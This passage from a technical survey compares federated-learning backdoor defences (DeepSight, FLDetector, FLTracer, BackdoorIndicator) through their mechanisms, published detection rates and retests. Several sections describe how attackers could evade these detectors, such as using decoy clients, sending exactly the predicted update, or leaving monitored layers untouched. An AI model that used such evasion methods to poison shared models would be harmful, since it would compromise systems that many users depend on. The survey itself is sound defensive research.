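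*CrowdGuard* (2022), which shares three authors with DeepSight, argues that random inputs do not produce meaningful predictions. Instead, it has other clients test each model on their real data. The tests run inside secure hardware to keep the models private, so every participating client must have this hardware.

### How the server decides on whole clusters

The server marks an update as suspicious if its number of threshold exceedings is at most half the median for the round. As with FLAME's clipping limit, attackers cannot easily manipulate this boundary as long as most clients are honest. The server accepts or rejects clients in clusters, so a mark alone does not determine whether a client is rejected.

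To form the clusters, DeepSight first runs HDBSCAN five times. One run uses the normalised energies, another uses the cosine distances between the changes to the output layer's biases, and three use division differences from separate sets of random inputs. For each run, the server gives two clients a distance of 0 if they are in the same cluster and 1 otherwise. It averages the distances from the three division-difference runs, averages the result with the distances from the other two runs, and runs HDBSCAN once more on the final distances. For example, two clients that were in the same cluster in every run except one of the division-difference runs end up 1/9 apart.

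The server accepts a cluster if fewer than a third of its members are marked suspicious, and otherwise rejects the whole cluster. Rieger and colleagues chose a third rather than a half because they expected malicious clients to be missed more often than honest ones were wrongly marked.

This vote can correct mistakes when each cluster contains only malicious or only honest clients. If three malicious clients form a cluster and only one is marked, the server still rejects all three. If three out of ten honest clients in a cluster are wrongly marked, the server still accepts all ten.

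The vote causes mistakes in mixed clusters. Suppose there are 15 honest clients and 5 malicious ones. Nine honest clients form one cluster, with none marked, and two malicious clients form another, with both marked. The remaining six honest and three malicious clients share a third cluster. No honest client in it is marked, but either two or all three of the malicious clients are.

| Marks in the mixed cluster | Decision on the mixed cluster | Missed attackers | Rejected honest clients | Recall | False positive rate | Attacker's share after filtering |
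|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 9 | Accept all nine | 3 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 3 of 9 | Reject all nine | 0 | 6 | 100% | 40% | 0% |

A single mark changes the outcome for nine clients. Rejecting only the marked clients would have worked better in both cases. With two marks in the mixed cluster, it would have raised recall from 40% to 80%, and with three, it would have given 100% recall with no false alarms.

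HDBSCAN can also leave clients outside every cluster, and DeepSight's pseudocode does not cover this case. If a programmer treats the leftover clients as one more cluster, the server will accept or reject them together, even though they may have nothing in common.

### Detection rates in the original paper

Rieger and colleagues tested DeepSight on word prediction, images, and malware detection in household devices' network traffic. They mostly report precision and the share of accepted updates that are benign. Recall and the true negative rate (the share of benign updates that the server accepts) can be calculated from these.

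| Task | Malicious clients | Recall | True negative rate | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with DeepSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction (Reddit posts) | 10 of 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Malware detection (traffic of a weather station) | 25 of 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 20 of 100 | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 0.3% |
| Small colour images (CIFAR-10) | 20 of 100 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
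| CIFAR-10, one class per client | 20 of 100 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

*Results from 2022. Recall and true negative rates are derived from the published figures.*

DeepSight improves on FLAME most clearly by raising fewer false alarms. On word prediction, DeepSight and an early version of FLAME both reduced attack success to 0%, but DeepSight's precision was 100% and FLAME's was 20.4%. Main-task accuracy was 22.6% with DeepSight, the same as without an attack or a defence, and 21.7% with FLAME.

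On CIFAR-10, DeepSight's filter accepted every client, so the 0% attack success was due entirely to what the server did after filtering.

Detection also varied between household devices. Across 24 device types, 97.1% of accepted updates were benign on average, and average attack success fell from 85.8% to 0%. But for one gateway, the filter rejected no updates. The malicious clients there averaged 27.75 threshold exceedings, just under the boundary of 29, and the honest ones averaged 57. At least some malicious updates were therefore below the boundary and counted as suspicious, but these evidently made up less than a third of their cluster, so the server accepted the whole cluster.

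Attackers who poisoned little of their data were also harder to detect. When they poisoned 8% or 10% of it, the filter missed 6 of 25 malicious updates, and at 5% it missed all 25. An appendix reports 100% recall for the same device at 10%, but the percentages in that part of the appendix fit 30 malicious clients rather than 25, so it probably describes a different experiment.

The appendix compares the signals separately. With 10% of the attackers' data poisoned, threshold exceedings alone caught 60% of malicious updates for a weather station, 50% for a camera and 37% for a smart plug, while the full filter caught all of them. On word prediction, clustering by division differences alone caught none, because honest users' writing differed so much that the malicious models, which closely resembled one another, looked like the main group. These results support combining the signals, but the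 comparison omits false positive rates, so it cannot show which signal works best.

In a harder test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and they poisoned between 5% and 20% of their data. The attackers hoped that the least poisoned updates would link the malicious cluster to the honest one. DeepSight rejected no honest updates and missed 19 malicious ones, a recall of 76%. Filtering cut the malicious share of updates from 40% to 13.7%. FLAME's filter caught none of the attackers in a very similar test, though both defences ended with 0% attack success.

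### Does clipping contain the attackers that the filter misses?

Rieger and colleagues claim that an update that gets past the filter carries only a weak backdoor, and that clipping stops the attacker from strengthening it by scaling the update. They tested this by giving attackers more varied poisoned data, which also directly tests DeepSight's premise. The attackers had to make the model overlook traffic from up to 13 phases of activity by Mirai, malware that takes over household devices. The figures below are attack success rates after ten rounds, averaged over nine device types.

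| Phases in the backdoor | No defence | Clipping only | Filtering only | Full DeepSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80.3% | 56.2% | 7.4% | 0% |
| 3 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 41.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 13.9% | 30.4% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 43.9% | 11.5% | 42.9% | 1.1% |

The filter did badly once the poisoned data was varied, as expected from the premise. With 13 phases, it made almost no difference to attack success. Clipping worked much better against complex backdoors than against the simplest one, where it did badly. Rieger and colleagues explain that the updates for complex backdoors are long even before the attacker scales them, so clipping removes more of their effect.

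It is harder to explain why the full system reduced the attack success of the 13-phase backdoor to 1.1%. If filtering has almost no effect on this backdoor, adding it to clipping should leave attack success near 11.5%. Part of the answer may be a further step in DeepSight. In the last round, the server averages the clipped updates of each cluster separately, including the rejected ones, and sends each client the average for its own cluster instead of one shared model. If the malicious clients are in a separate cluster, their final updates cannot reach anyone else, even if the filter never flagged them.

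This step may also have contributed to the 0% attack success on CIFAR-10 and for the gateway. Rieger and colleagues credit the gateway result to both clipping and the separation of honest from malicious models. This protection would be absent in a service that needs a single model for everyone, or in a test that measures attack success on one shared model.

The longest attack in the paper lasted 150 rounds and used a backdoor based on rare inputs, with ten clients per round on CIFAR-10. DeepSight reduced attack success from 53.1% to 7.1%, below the 11.2% measured on an unattacked model. This is better evidence that DeepSight can contain an attack than a short test would be, but the paper does not report how many malicious updates DeepSight caught.

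An attacker might also leave the output layer unchanged, since two of the three signals depend on it. Rieger and colleagues found that the attacker then could not train the backdoor even into its own model, despite poisoning 90% of its data and making up to 100,000 passes over it. In another experiment, the attacker trained its models to produce division differences like those of honest clients. This evaded that signal but not the others, and the attack failed.

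### Honest clients with few classes

DeepSight assumes that poisoned data is narrower than honest data, so it fails when honest data is just as narrow. In the CIFAR-10 test with one class per client, it flagged nobody. The marking rule guarantees this result when most clients have one threshold exceeding. The median is then 1 and the boundary is 0.5, but every update has at least one exceeding because its largest energy is always above the cutoff. No update falls below the boundary, so the rule spares malicious clients along with honest ones.

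If the median is 2, DeepSight's text and pseudocode give different results. The pseudocode marks a client as suspicious if its count is at or below the boundary, which includes a client with one exceeding. The text requires the count to be below the boundary, which would clear every client. On a model with few labels, this difference could determine whether the filter works at all.

DeepSight could also reject honest clients if only a minority of them have narrow data. Suppose most clients have eight threshold exceedings, so the boundary is four, and a few clients who photograph only birds and dogs have two. The server would mark those few as suspicious and, because their data is similar, would probably put them in one cluster and reject them all. DeepSight was meant to keep such clients in training. The test with one class per client does not cover this situation because everyone's data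 was equally narrow.

The amount of poisoned data that stands out therefore depends on how varied honest data is. One measure of variety is the chance that two random examples from the same client have the same label. With ten classes and IID data, the chance is 10% for an honest client and about 19% for a malicious client that gives the target label to 20 of every 64 examples. If the data is non-IID and follows a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5, the average chance is 25% for an honest client and 26% for a malicious one, so poisoned data is hardly less varied than honest data.

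### Retests in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Dao and colleagues tested DeepSight at this level of unevenness and poisoning, using the same 300-round CIFAR-10 attacks they used against clipping.

| Attack | Recall | Precision | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with DeepSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel trigger | 10.4% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| Trigger split between clients | 16.6% | 11.4% | 37.8% | 24.3% |
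| Rare inputs | 7.7% | 5.4% | 46.6% | 49.7% |
| Optimised trigger (A3FL) | 2.7% | 1.3% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Optimised trigger (IBA) | 1.2% | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

In the rounds that count towards precision, at least one of the ten clients was malicious, so rejecting clients at random would have given a precision of 10% or more. DeepSight's precision was lower than that against four of the five attacks. Against the fixed trigger, its filter probably rejected a larger share of honest updates than of malicious ones, which raises the attacker's share of the remaining updates. Attack success with this trigger was ten points higher than without a defence.

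These results contradict the claim that DeepSight's other steps limit the harm from what the filter misses, at least for long attacks on uneven image data. The contradiction is incomplete because Dao and colleagues describe DeepSight only as a filter and may have tested it without clipping or separate averaging. In the same benchmark, attacks succeeded less often under clipping alone (48.9% with the fixed trigger and 9.5% with the split trigger) than under DeepSight. Adding clipping to DeepSight might therefore have helped, but nearly half of the images with the fixed trigger would probably still have fooled the model.

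Dao and colleagues found that the published code for the 3DFed attack calculates DeepSight's cluster distances incorrectly, which greatly reduces DeepSight's ability to detect malicious updates. Any claim that an attack defeats DeepSight is therefore doubtful if it relies on that code.

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) also found that backdoors survived DeepSight. In one test, a central server trained a model on smartphone sensor readings while 15% of clients used the Neurotoxin attack, which plants the backdoor in parameters that honest training rarely changes, so later updates are less likely to erase it. DeepSight was one of three defences that left moderate to high attack success, up to 84%, while FLAME kept it to about 16% to 21%. The benchmark doesn't report precision or recall, so its results don't show whether DeepSight's filter missed the attackers or rejected too many honest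 clients.

Bouchiha and colleagues also compared even and uneven data in a system without a server, where each client filters its neighbours' models. With DeepSight, attack success was higher on uneven data in five of six comparisons. The largest increase was on traffic signs under A3FL, from 56.0% to 77.4%. Because each client receives only its neighbours' models, the absolute figures may not apply to a central server, but the direction of the difference is consistent with the premise.

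DeepSight did much better on FEMNIST, the set of handwritten characters. Dao and colleagues measured a recall of 93.7% and a precision of 58.1% against the fixed trigger. Each client holds one person's writing, and there are 62 possible characters, so honest data usually covers many labels and a client whose data concentrates on one label is easier to notice. But recall was 56.7% against rare inputs and 31.4% against IBA. Dao and colleagues do not report the attack success that remained with DeepSight on this dataset.

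On FEMNIST, DeepSight also had a false positive rate of 25.6% in rounds without any attacker, compared with 39.3% for FLAME. The original paper reported almost no false alarms, so DeepSight's main advantage over FLAME may be smaller on data from real people. The model's accuracy was similar with both, at 73.7% with DeepSight and 72.6% with FLAME.

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) examined how false alarms from another detector, FedMAST, were distributed among clients. FedMAST wrongly flagged 24% to 29% of honest updates overall, but 82% to 93% of those trained on the five most affected portions of the data, so a few clients had almost no influence on the model. DeepSight's false alarms could be similarly concentrated, because a client with narrow data will usually have narrow data in the next round too.

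## FLDetector: checking each client against its own past

An honest client with unusual data tends to send unusual updates in every round, which counts against it in FLAME and DeepSight. *FLDetector* (KDD 2022) instead compares each client with its own past, based on the observation that attackers who manipulate their updates are inconsistent from round to round. The server predicts a client's next update from its previous one and treats the client as suspicious if its updates keep departing from the predictions.

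### Predicting the next update

FLDetector treats an update as a gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the client's training error would rise if that parameter increased. The server subtracts the combined gradient, multiplied by a step size, from the shared model. (The updates in earlier sections have the opposite sign, because the server adds them.)

If a client's data stays the same, its gradient changes only because the shared model has changed. The mean value theorem from calculus gives the relation

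gᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + Hᵢ(t) · (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

where gᵢ(t) is the update from client i in round t and wₜ is the shared model. Hᵢ(t) is the client's Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient responds when the parameters move, averaged along the line between the two models.

The server cannot calculate this Hessian because it depends on the client's data. The table would also have a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. FLDetector therefore uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates the Hessian's effect from recent changes in the shared model and the matching changes in the combined update. This produces a single estimate Ĥ, which the server applies to every client:

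ĝᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + Ĥ(t) · (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

With one parameter, the estimate Ĥ is the change in the combined gradient divided by the change in the parameter. If the parameter fell by 0.4 and the combined gradient fell by 0.2, then Ĥ = 0.5. If the parameter now falls by another 0.4, the server expects every client's gradient to fall by 0.2.

### From prediction errors to a verdict

The prediction error dᵢ(t) is the Euclidean distance between the predicted and the actual update. The server divides each error by the total for the round, then averages the results over the last N rounds to get the client's suspicion score:

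sᵢ(t) = (1/N) Σᵣ dᵢ(t−r) / Σⱼ dⱼ(t−r), for r = 0, …, N−1

Here is one round of the one-parameter example with five clients, where E is malicious.

| Client | Last update | Predicted update | Actual update | Error | Share of total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
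| E | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose E's share is 0.4 and then 0.6 in the next two rounds, while C's is 0.1 in both. Averaged over N = 3 rounds, E's score is 0.5 and C's is 0.13. Averaging keeps one bad round from getting C flagged as malicious.

Some client always has the highest score, so the server must first decide whether the scores form more than one group. It rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and clusters them using k-means, which places k centres and assigns each score to the nearest one. Let Vₖ be the spread that remains within the clusters. The gap statistic compares it with the spread Vₖ* in sets of random, evenly scattered scores:

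Gap(k) = average of log Vₖ* − log Vₖ

The server chooses the smallest k for which Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k+1) − sₖ₊₁, where sₖ₊₁ allows for chance variation among the random sets. If k is 1, the server accepts every client. Otherwise, it splits the clients into two groups by score and flags the group with the higher average.

The test detects a gap between scores but not its cause, and honest clients' scores can also split into two groups. Dou and colleagues criticize existing detectors for often flagging honest clients, especially when attacks are mixed. Because scores are relative, an attacker might also use a decoy to avoid detection. Suppose a sixth client joins the example as the decoy and sends an update with an error of 100. E's share of the total error falls from 0.5 to 0.005, and the two-way split separates the decoy from everyone else. The server would have to remove the decoy and repeat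 the test to find E.

After FLDetector flags clients, the server removes them and restarts training with the rest. Its mistakes therefore last longer than those of FLAME and DeepSight, which check clients separately in each round, so a rejected client can return in the next. If 28 of 100 clients are malicious, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 5%, an average of 2.8 malicious and 68.4 honest clients remain. The attacker then controls 3.9% of the clients throughout the new training run, and the wrongly flagged honest clients contribute nothing to it.

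### Which attacks are hard to predict?

The formulas suggest that FLDetector should work much better against some attacks than others. If an honest client trains on fixed data and random variation is small, its prediction error is

‖(Hᵢ − Ĥ)(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)‖

This is close to zero when the client's Hessian resembles the shared estimate. Now suppose a malicious client multiplies its update by c. Its gradient then changes c times as much as the server expects, and the error becomes

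‖(cHᵢ − Ĥ)(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)‖

In the one-parameter example, the server predicts a change of −0.2. If a client multiplies its updates by ten in every round, its update changes by −2.0, an error of 1.8. FLDetector can therefore catch attackers that scale their updates consistently as well as those that behave erratically.

FLDetector is much worse at catching a client that trains normally on a fixed set of poisoned examples and does not scale its update. That update is a real gradient and follows the same equation as an honest client's, so its prediction error is unusual only if the client's Hessian is. Clipping already weakens scaled updates but does not stop slow, unscaled backdoors, which are also the attacks FLDetector helps least against.

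The single Hessian estimate also weakens the protection for honest clients with unusual data. If such a client has a Hessian of 1.5 in the example, its gradient falls by 0.6 and its error is 0.4, almost as large as E's. Averaging over rounds does not help, because the mismatch recurs every round. If ten of 72 honest clients were grouped with 28 malicious ones, precision would be 74%.

### The original experiments

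The 2022 experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, with 28% of clients malicious. Every client took part in every round. The server started looking for attackers in round 50 and averaged errors over ten rounds. The attacks included untargeted poisoning, a scaled backdoor and a backdoor with its trigger split between clients.

*FLDetector* reports accurate detection under several attacks, but a detector that flagged nobody would already be 72% accurate here, because 72% of the clients are benign. The method is meant to remove most of the attackers and leave the rest to a robust aggregation rule, which limits the influence of extreme updates, for example by taking the median of each parameter instead of the average.

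On MNIST, the paper reports near-perfect detection of the scaled and split-trigger backdoors, and attack success of about half a percent after the server removed the flagged clients. A server that simply averages the updates needs detection this complete, because one remaining attacker may be enough to plant a backdoor. If the server removes 27 of 28 attackers, recall is 96%, but the backdoor could still succeed. With 73 clients left, the last attacker can multiply its update by 73 so that averaging adds the full update to the model.

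The experiments also included attackers who were active only periodically, and FLDetector detected them at around round 60. Because the score is averaged over ten rounds, it still reflects an attack for some time after the client has gone back to normal. It also responds slowly when an attack begins, since nine of the ten rounds in the average are still honest after the first malicious one.

### How much gets in before the first check

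If 28% of clients are malicious and FLDetector makes no check before round 50, the attacker supplies 28% of the updates in each of the first 49 rounds. In *FLTracer*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that backdoors needed an average of 36 rounds to reach 90% attack success, excluding single-round attacks. A backdoor could therefore be working before the first check. However, those attacks started from a converged model, and backdoors take hold more slowly early in training.

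Restarting removes the poisoning that entered before detection, if the server has found the attackers. It doesn't help anyone who has already used the poisoned model, and the clients must repeat their work. Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, consider restarting impractical, partly because new malicious clients could join the next run. They instead use stored updates to estimate what the affected rounds would have looked like without the attack. They report that this takes at least 20 times less computation than retraining and that accuracy on MNIST recovers from about 9% to 90%.

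A detector that relies on past updates needs some other protection at the beginning, when there are none. In *SecureAFL* (2026), a method for systems in which clients send updates at different times, the server clips every update in the first round, which limits the damage but doesn't identify malicious clients.

### Clients that come and go

FLDetector also needs clients to return often. If the server draws 10 of 100 clients at random each round, a participating client has a 10% chance of having taken part in the previous round, and the average gap between appearances is ten rounds. The server could predict from an older update, but the shared model would have moved further since then, so the estimated Hessian would be less reliable. Filling a ten-observation window would take about 100 rounds instead of ten.

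Larger prediction errors among honest clients either hide the malicious ones, which lowers recall, or cause false alarms, which lowers precision, depending on where the gap in the scores falls. In a large network, most phones may participate too rarely to build up a useful history.

The server must also recognise a returning client and keep its last update. For a word predictor with 20 million four-byte parameters, each stored update takes 80 megabytes, so storing one for each of a hundred clients would take 8 gigabytes, and for a million clients 80 terabytes. A client that can register under a new name can start again with a clean record. Secure aggregation is also a problem because it hides the individual updates that the server needs to store.

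Zhang and colleagues also object that FLDetector assumes each honest client's data stays constant. When a car starts driving at night, its camera images change and its past updates become a poor guide to the next one. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector could not identify attackers accurately in many cases, and attributed this to differences between clients' data (non-IID data). This result supports the paper's case for a rival method, which traces attackers after training, but the shared Hessian is a plausible cause of the problem.

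### FLTracer: combining history with comparison between clients

Other detectors use a client's history without predicting its whole update, for instance by scoring it on how clusterings from past rounds classified it. FLTracer predicts a compact description of the client's model instead. In an image network, each layer contains convolution kernels, small filters that respond to patterns such as edges. The server scores how unusual each client's kernels are within the round. For each layer, it then compares these scores with the same client's average from earlier rounds:

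domain distance = average over kernels of (current score − reference score)

FLTracer predicts this distance with a Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity by combining a model of how it evolves with past measurements. It fits the model for each client using three rounds of updates, then compares the predicted distance with the actual one. A sudden jump, especially in the deeper layers, suggests that the client has begun to train on different data.

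FLTracer usually rejects a client on this evidence only if its kernels also look unusual compared with those of other clients. An honest client with rare data may fail the comparison with others but should pass the one with its own past. This addresses the weakness of FLAME and DeepSight.

Three other checks use no history. They compare the signs of the parameter changes, their order of size across clients, and the changes to the output layer. Failing any one of them is enough for rejection. Each check reduces a client's update to a number z and flags it if

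|z − median| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation) > 2.5

where the median absolute deviation is the typical distance from the median. Zhang and colleagues write that a client above this threshold has a 99.38% probability of being malicious. That is a misreading. In a normal distribution, 99.38% is the share of values less than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and about 1.2% of honest clients would exceed the threshold in one direction or the other. The probability that a flagged client is malicious also depends on how many attackers there are.

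FLTracer's headline figures, an average recall of 96.88% and a false positive rate of 2.67%, combine 57 tests on non-IID data.

| Tests | Number of settings | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted poisoning | 33 | 95.24% | 2.95% |
| Backdoors | 24 | 99.13% | 2.29% |
| All attacks | 57 | 96.88% | 2.67% |
| No attack | – | – | 8.00% |

*Results from 2023. The overall averages weight each attack setting equally.*

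The data covered handwritten characters, CIFAR-10, traffic signs, smartphone sensor readings and driving images. Most tests had 100 clients, and the server selected 10 of them per round, or 20 for some attacks. For most datasets, Zhang and colleagues created uneven data using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5. Attackers usually made up 10% of the clients in backdoor tests and 20% in untargeted ones.

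With 10% malicious clients, the average backdoor figures imply a precision of about 83%. In rounds without an attack, the 8% false positive rate means the server discarded eight honest updates every ten rounds, with ten clients per round. This did not visibly reduce average accuracy, which was 84.65% with FLTracer and 84.38% without it. On the same 24 backdoor tests, FLAME had an average recall of 47.67% and a false positive rate of 29.34%.

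The timing of the attacks favoured FLTracer's history check. Backdoor attacks on most datasets began in round 200, when the model had already converged. By then, a client that took part in one round out of ten had sent about 20 honest updates, which the server could compare with the attack. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who poisoned from the first round and so had no honest history. On CIFAR-10, FLTracer's other checks still held attack success to 13.99%, though main-task accuracy fell by 2.41 points.

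Removing parts of FLTracer shows that history contributes less than the headline claim suggests. Against a simple pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, removing the Kalman filter, which is the part that uses history, left recall at 100% and lowered the false positive rate from 2.33% to 0.78%. Against a backdoor trained to preserve ordinary behaviour more carefully, removing the filter raised the false positive rate from 6.78% to 14.70%. When the attacker reversed the signs of its updates, removing the three checks that don't use history reduced recall from 82.5% to 14%.

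The published false positive rates are inconsistent in at least one place. In the main results for the pixel trigger, FLTracer has a rate of 2.33% and a competing detector, DnC, has 0.22%, but a later comparison of the same setting reverses the two figures. The component tests also give 2.33% for FLTracer, so the later comparison probably has the columns swapped. If so, DnC was the more precise detector in this setting, although FLTracer did better on average.

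Low recall did not always mean serious damage. FLTracer caught only 75% of malicious updates in one CIFAR-10 test in which attackers mislabelled images, but main-task accuracy fell by 2.2 points because the attack was weak. An attacker who knew FLTracer's design and could see every honest update did more harm by leaving suspicious layers unmodified. After 100 rounds, the backdoor worked on 27.09% of triggered images.

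FLTracer allows for gradual changes in honest data by updating part of each client's model every round. In a test with driving images, clients began with daytime scenes, then added dusk and later night. FLTracer kept the backdoor out even though the attack began at the same time as the first change. But the server may reject an honest client whose data changes abruptly, which Zhang and colleagues accept to keep poisoned updates out. They did not include FLDetector in their comparison, so these results don't show which of the two methods works better.

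### Attackers who stay consistent

An attacker can try to remove the inconsistency that FLDetector looks for. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) explains that earlier untargeted attacks partly cancel themselves out because they push the model in different directions from one round to the next. Its attack, PoisonedFL, keeps its updates consistent across rounds and adjusts their strength. This consistency increases the damage and may also help the attacker avoid detection.

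Under the prediction formula, a malicious client that sends the same update every round has a prediction error of only ‖Ĥ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)‖, which becomes small once the shared model is changing slowly. An attacker who knows the algorithm could reduce the error further. It receives the shared model every round, so if it also knows the step size, it can work out the combined updates, estimate Ĥ and send exactly the update that the server predicts. The attacker could then choose only its first update, but pushing the model steadily in one harmful direction may be enough.

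Such an attacker could turn the detector against honest clients. Its prediction errors would be near zero, while honest clients would still have errors from random variation and uneven data. If the gap statistic indicated two groups, the server would flag the honest group because its scores would be higher. Recall would be 0%, and training could restart with mostly malicious clients.

Ding, Yang and Huang (2025), in *FedDLAD*, include FLDetector among the detectors that sort clients once and do not recheck the accepted group. They argue that on non-IID data, malicious clients can remain in that group and build up a backdoor over many rounds.

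Shaaban and colleagues tested attackers who coordinate through their own server, which tailors each malicious update to the defence. The attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 92.62% to 9.22% against MUD-HoG, which, like FLDetector, tracks clients' past gradients. The two detectors work differently, so the result does not apply directly to FLDetector, but it shows that tracking past gradients is not enough by itself to stop such an attack.

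Their own defence is closer to FLDetector. It predicts each client's update using L-BFGS and judges clients over a window of rounds. They report that detection and recovery together brought accuracy back above 90%. The two results are compatible because their attack adds random perturbations and adapts from round to round, which can make an update look normal beside other clients' updates but hard to predict from the client's own past updates. This check would not catch an attacker who always sent the predicted update.

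## BackdoorIndicator: testing what an update does

An attacker can evade a detector that compares updates by making the malicious update look honest. Attackers who trained in small steps evaded FLAME this way. Li and Dai consider this a weakness of every method that relies on statistics of the uploaded parameters, so their detector, BackdoorIndicator, tests how the returned models behave. Before each round, the server trains the shared model on a useless task, and afterwards it checks which clients' models can still perform it. Planting a backdoor tends to preserve this ability, which honest training tends to erase.

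### How one backdoor preserves another

The idea came from an experiment on a single machine. Li and Dai trained a CIFAR-10 classifier and planted two backdoors one after the other, both with the same target label. A striped wall behind a car triggered the first, and a small pixel pattern triggered the second. When they stopped planting the first backdoor and trained only on ordinary images, its success rate fell to zero. When they planted the second instead, the first backdoor's success rate seemed to fall almost as fast.

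Batch normalisation made the second result misleading. This standard component rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance, and keeps running averages of both for use after training. These averages drift when the training data changes, and the new values no longer suited images with the first trigger. When Li and Dai restored the averages from just before the switch, they found that the first backdoor had largely survived.

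They explain this by noting that images with a trigger are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ from the ordinary images of the target class. A backdoor teaches the model to assign such unfamiliar images to the target label. Ordinary training gradually erases that link, while a second backdoor with the same target reinforces it, even if its trigger looks different. Li and Dai caution that their observation may not hold for every pair of backdoors. The detector depends on it holding widely because the server cannot know which backdoor an attacker will choose.

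The target label matters. In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) planted two backdoors with different target labels, and the second erased the first faster than ordinary training did.

### One round with the indicator task

Li and Dai call the server's useless task the indicator task. A round has five steps:

1. The server takes about 800 images that belong to none of the main task's classes and gives each one a random label from the main task. For a CIFAR-10 model, the images come from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes.
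2. The server saves the shared model's batch-normalisation averages, trains the model on the indicator images and saves the new averages as well.
3. It restores the original averages, so that the model still works on ordinary images, and sends the model to the clients, who train as usual.
4. In each returned model, it inserts the averages from the indicator training and measures accuracy on the indicator images, separately for each label.
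5. It rejects every model whose highest accuracy on any label reaches a threshold. It averages the remaining updates and adds the result to the model it sent out.

The training in step 2 minimises

error on the indicator images + λ · ‖w − G‖

where G is the shared model, w is the model in training and λ is a weight, normally 0.1. The second term keeps the server from damaging the main task. Without it, main-task accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 84.8% at the normal setting.

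The server measures a returned model's accuracy on each label separately because the attacker's target label is unknown. With ten labels, each has about 80 indicator images. Suppose a model gives the assigned label to 30 of the 80 images labelled "bird" and 78 of the 80 labelled "truck". Its highest accuracy on any label is 97.5%, so the server rejects the model and treats "truck" as the target.

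Li and Dai set the threshold at 95% for CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, and at 85% for CIFAR-100, because a backdoor preserves the indicator task less well when there are more classes. Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the false positive rate. Suppose the malicious model in a round scores 96%, two honest models score 97% and 92%, and the rest score below 80%. With a threshold of 95%, the server flags the malicious model and one honest model, so precision is 50%. At 90%, it also flags the second honest model, so precision falls to 33% and recall stays the same. At 98%, it flags none of them.

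Using the highest score also gives each honest model ten chances to be rejected. If each label independently had a 2.5% chance of reaching the threshold, the server would reject 22% of honest models.

### Detection rates on three datasets

Li and Dai compared BackdoorIndicator with five other defences in the 48 CIFAR-10 settings they used to test FLAME. One of the five, FoolsGold, gives a client less weight if its past updates point in a similar direction to another client's. Li and Dai counted a client as flagged if its weight fell below 0.5.

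| Defence | CIFAR-10, mean of 48 settings | CIFAR-100, pixel trigger | EMNIST, pixel trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / – / 64% | – / – / 84.5% | – / – / 91.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 0% / 44% / 77% | 0% / 44.3% / 87.8% | 5.0% / 43.5% / 99.1% |
| FLAME | 1% / 44% / 79% | 0.4% / 44.2% / 87.8% | 41.0% / 39.6% / 97.6% |
| RFLBAT | 0% / 11% / 62% | 0.4% / 9.7% / 85.5% | 1.0% / 10.0% / 90.4% |
| DeepSight | 5% / 6% / 49% | 6.4% / 2.7% / 61.3% | 19.0% / 12.8% / 51.4% |
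| FoolsGold | 39% / 48% / 47% | 0% / 0% / 84.4% | 52.0% / 46.4% / 73.6% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 72% / 24% / 15% | 85.2% / 15.8% / 7.3% | 99.0% / 35.4% / 9.6% |

*Recall / false positive rate / attack success rate, from Li and Dai (2024). The CIFAR-10 means are calculated from their individual results. One of the ten clients in each round was malicious.*

BackdoorIndicator is the only defence in the table with high recall and low attack success on all three datasets, but its precision was poor. With one attacker among ten clients, the CIFAR-10 averages imply a precision of about 25%, or three honest updates rejected for every malicious one. On EMNIST it was about 24%, despite almost complete recall. These false alarms did little visible harm to main-task accuracy, which was never more than 3.4 points below that of the undefended model in the 48 settings and was sometimes higher.

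BackdoorIndicator was better at detecting attacks that began later in training. On CIFAR-10, its average recall was 64% for attacks that began in round 400, 74% for round 800 and 80% for round 1,200, while its false positive rate fell from 29% to 21%. Li and Dai attribute the drop in false positives to honest updates becoming smaller and more alike as training proceeds.

BackdoorIndicator also doesn't need an honest majority, because it tests each model separately. When six of the ten clients in each round were malicious, recall was 93.8% and attack success was 6.1%. FoolsGold had even higher recall against groups of attackers, at least 99%, because it is designed to detect several clients with the same goal. But it also flagged 30% to 43% of honest clients.

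### When attackers get through

BackdoorIndicator is worse at catching attackers who train in larger steps, which is the opposite of FLAME's weakness. Li and Dai explain that larger steps erase the indicator task faster, even when the client is planting a backdoor. Detection worsened most on the most evenly distributed data.

| Attacker's learning rate | α = 0.2 (most uneven) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 (most even) |
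|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.0% / 19.7% / 11.5% | 99.2% / 9.9% / 10.7% | 100% / 9.5% / 9.6% |
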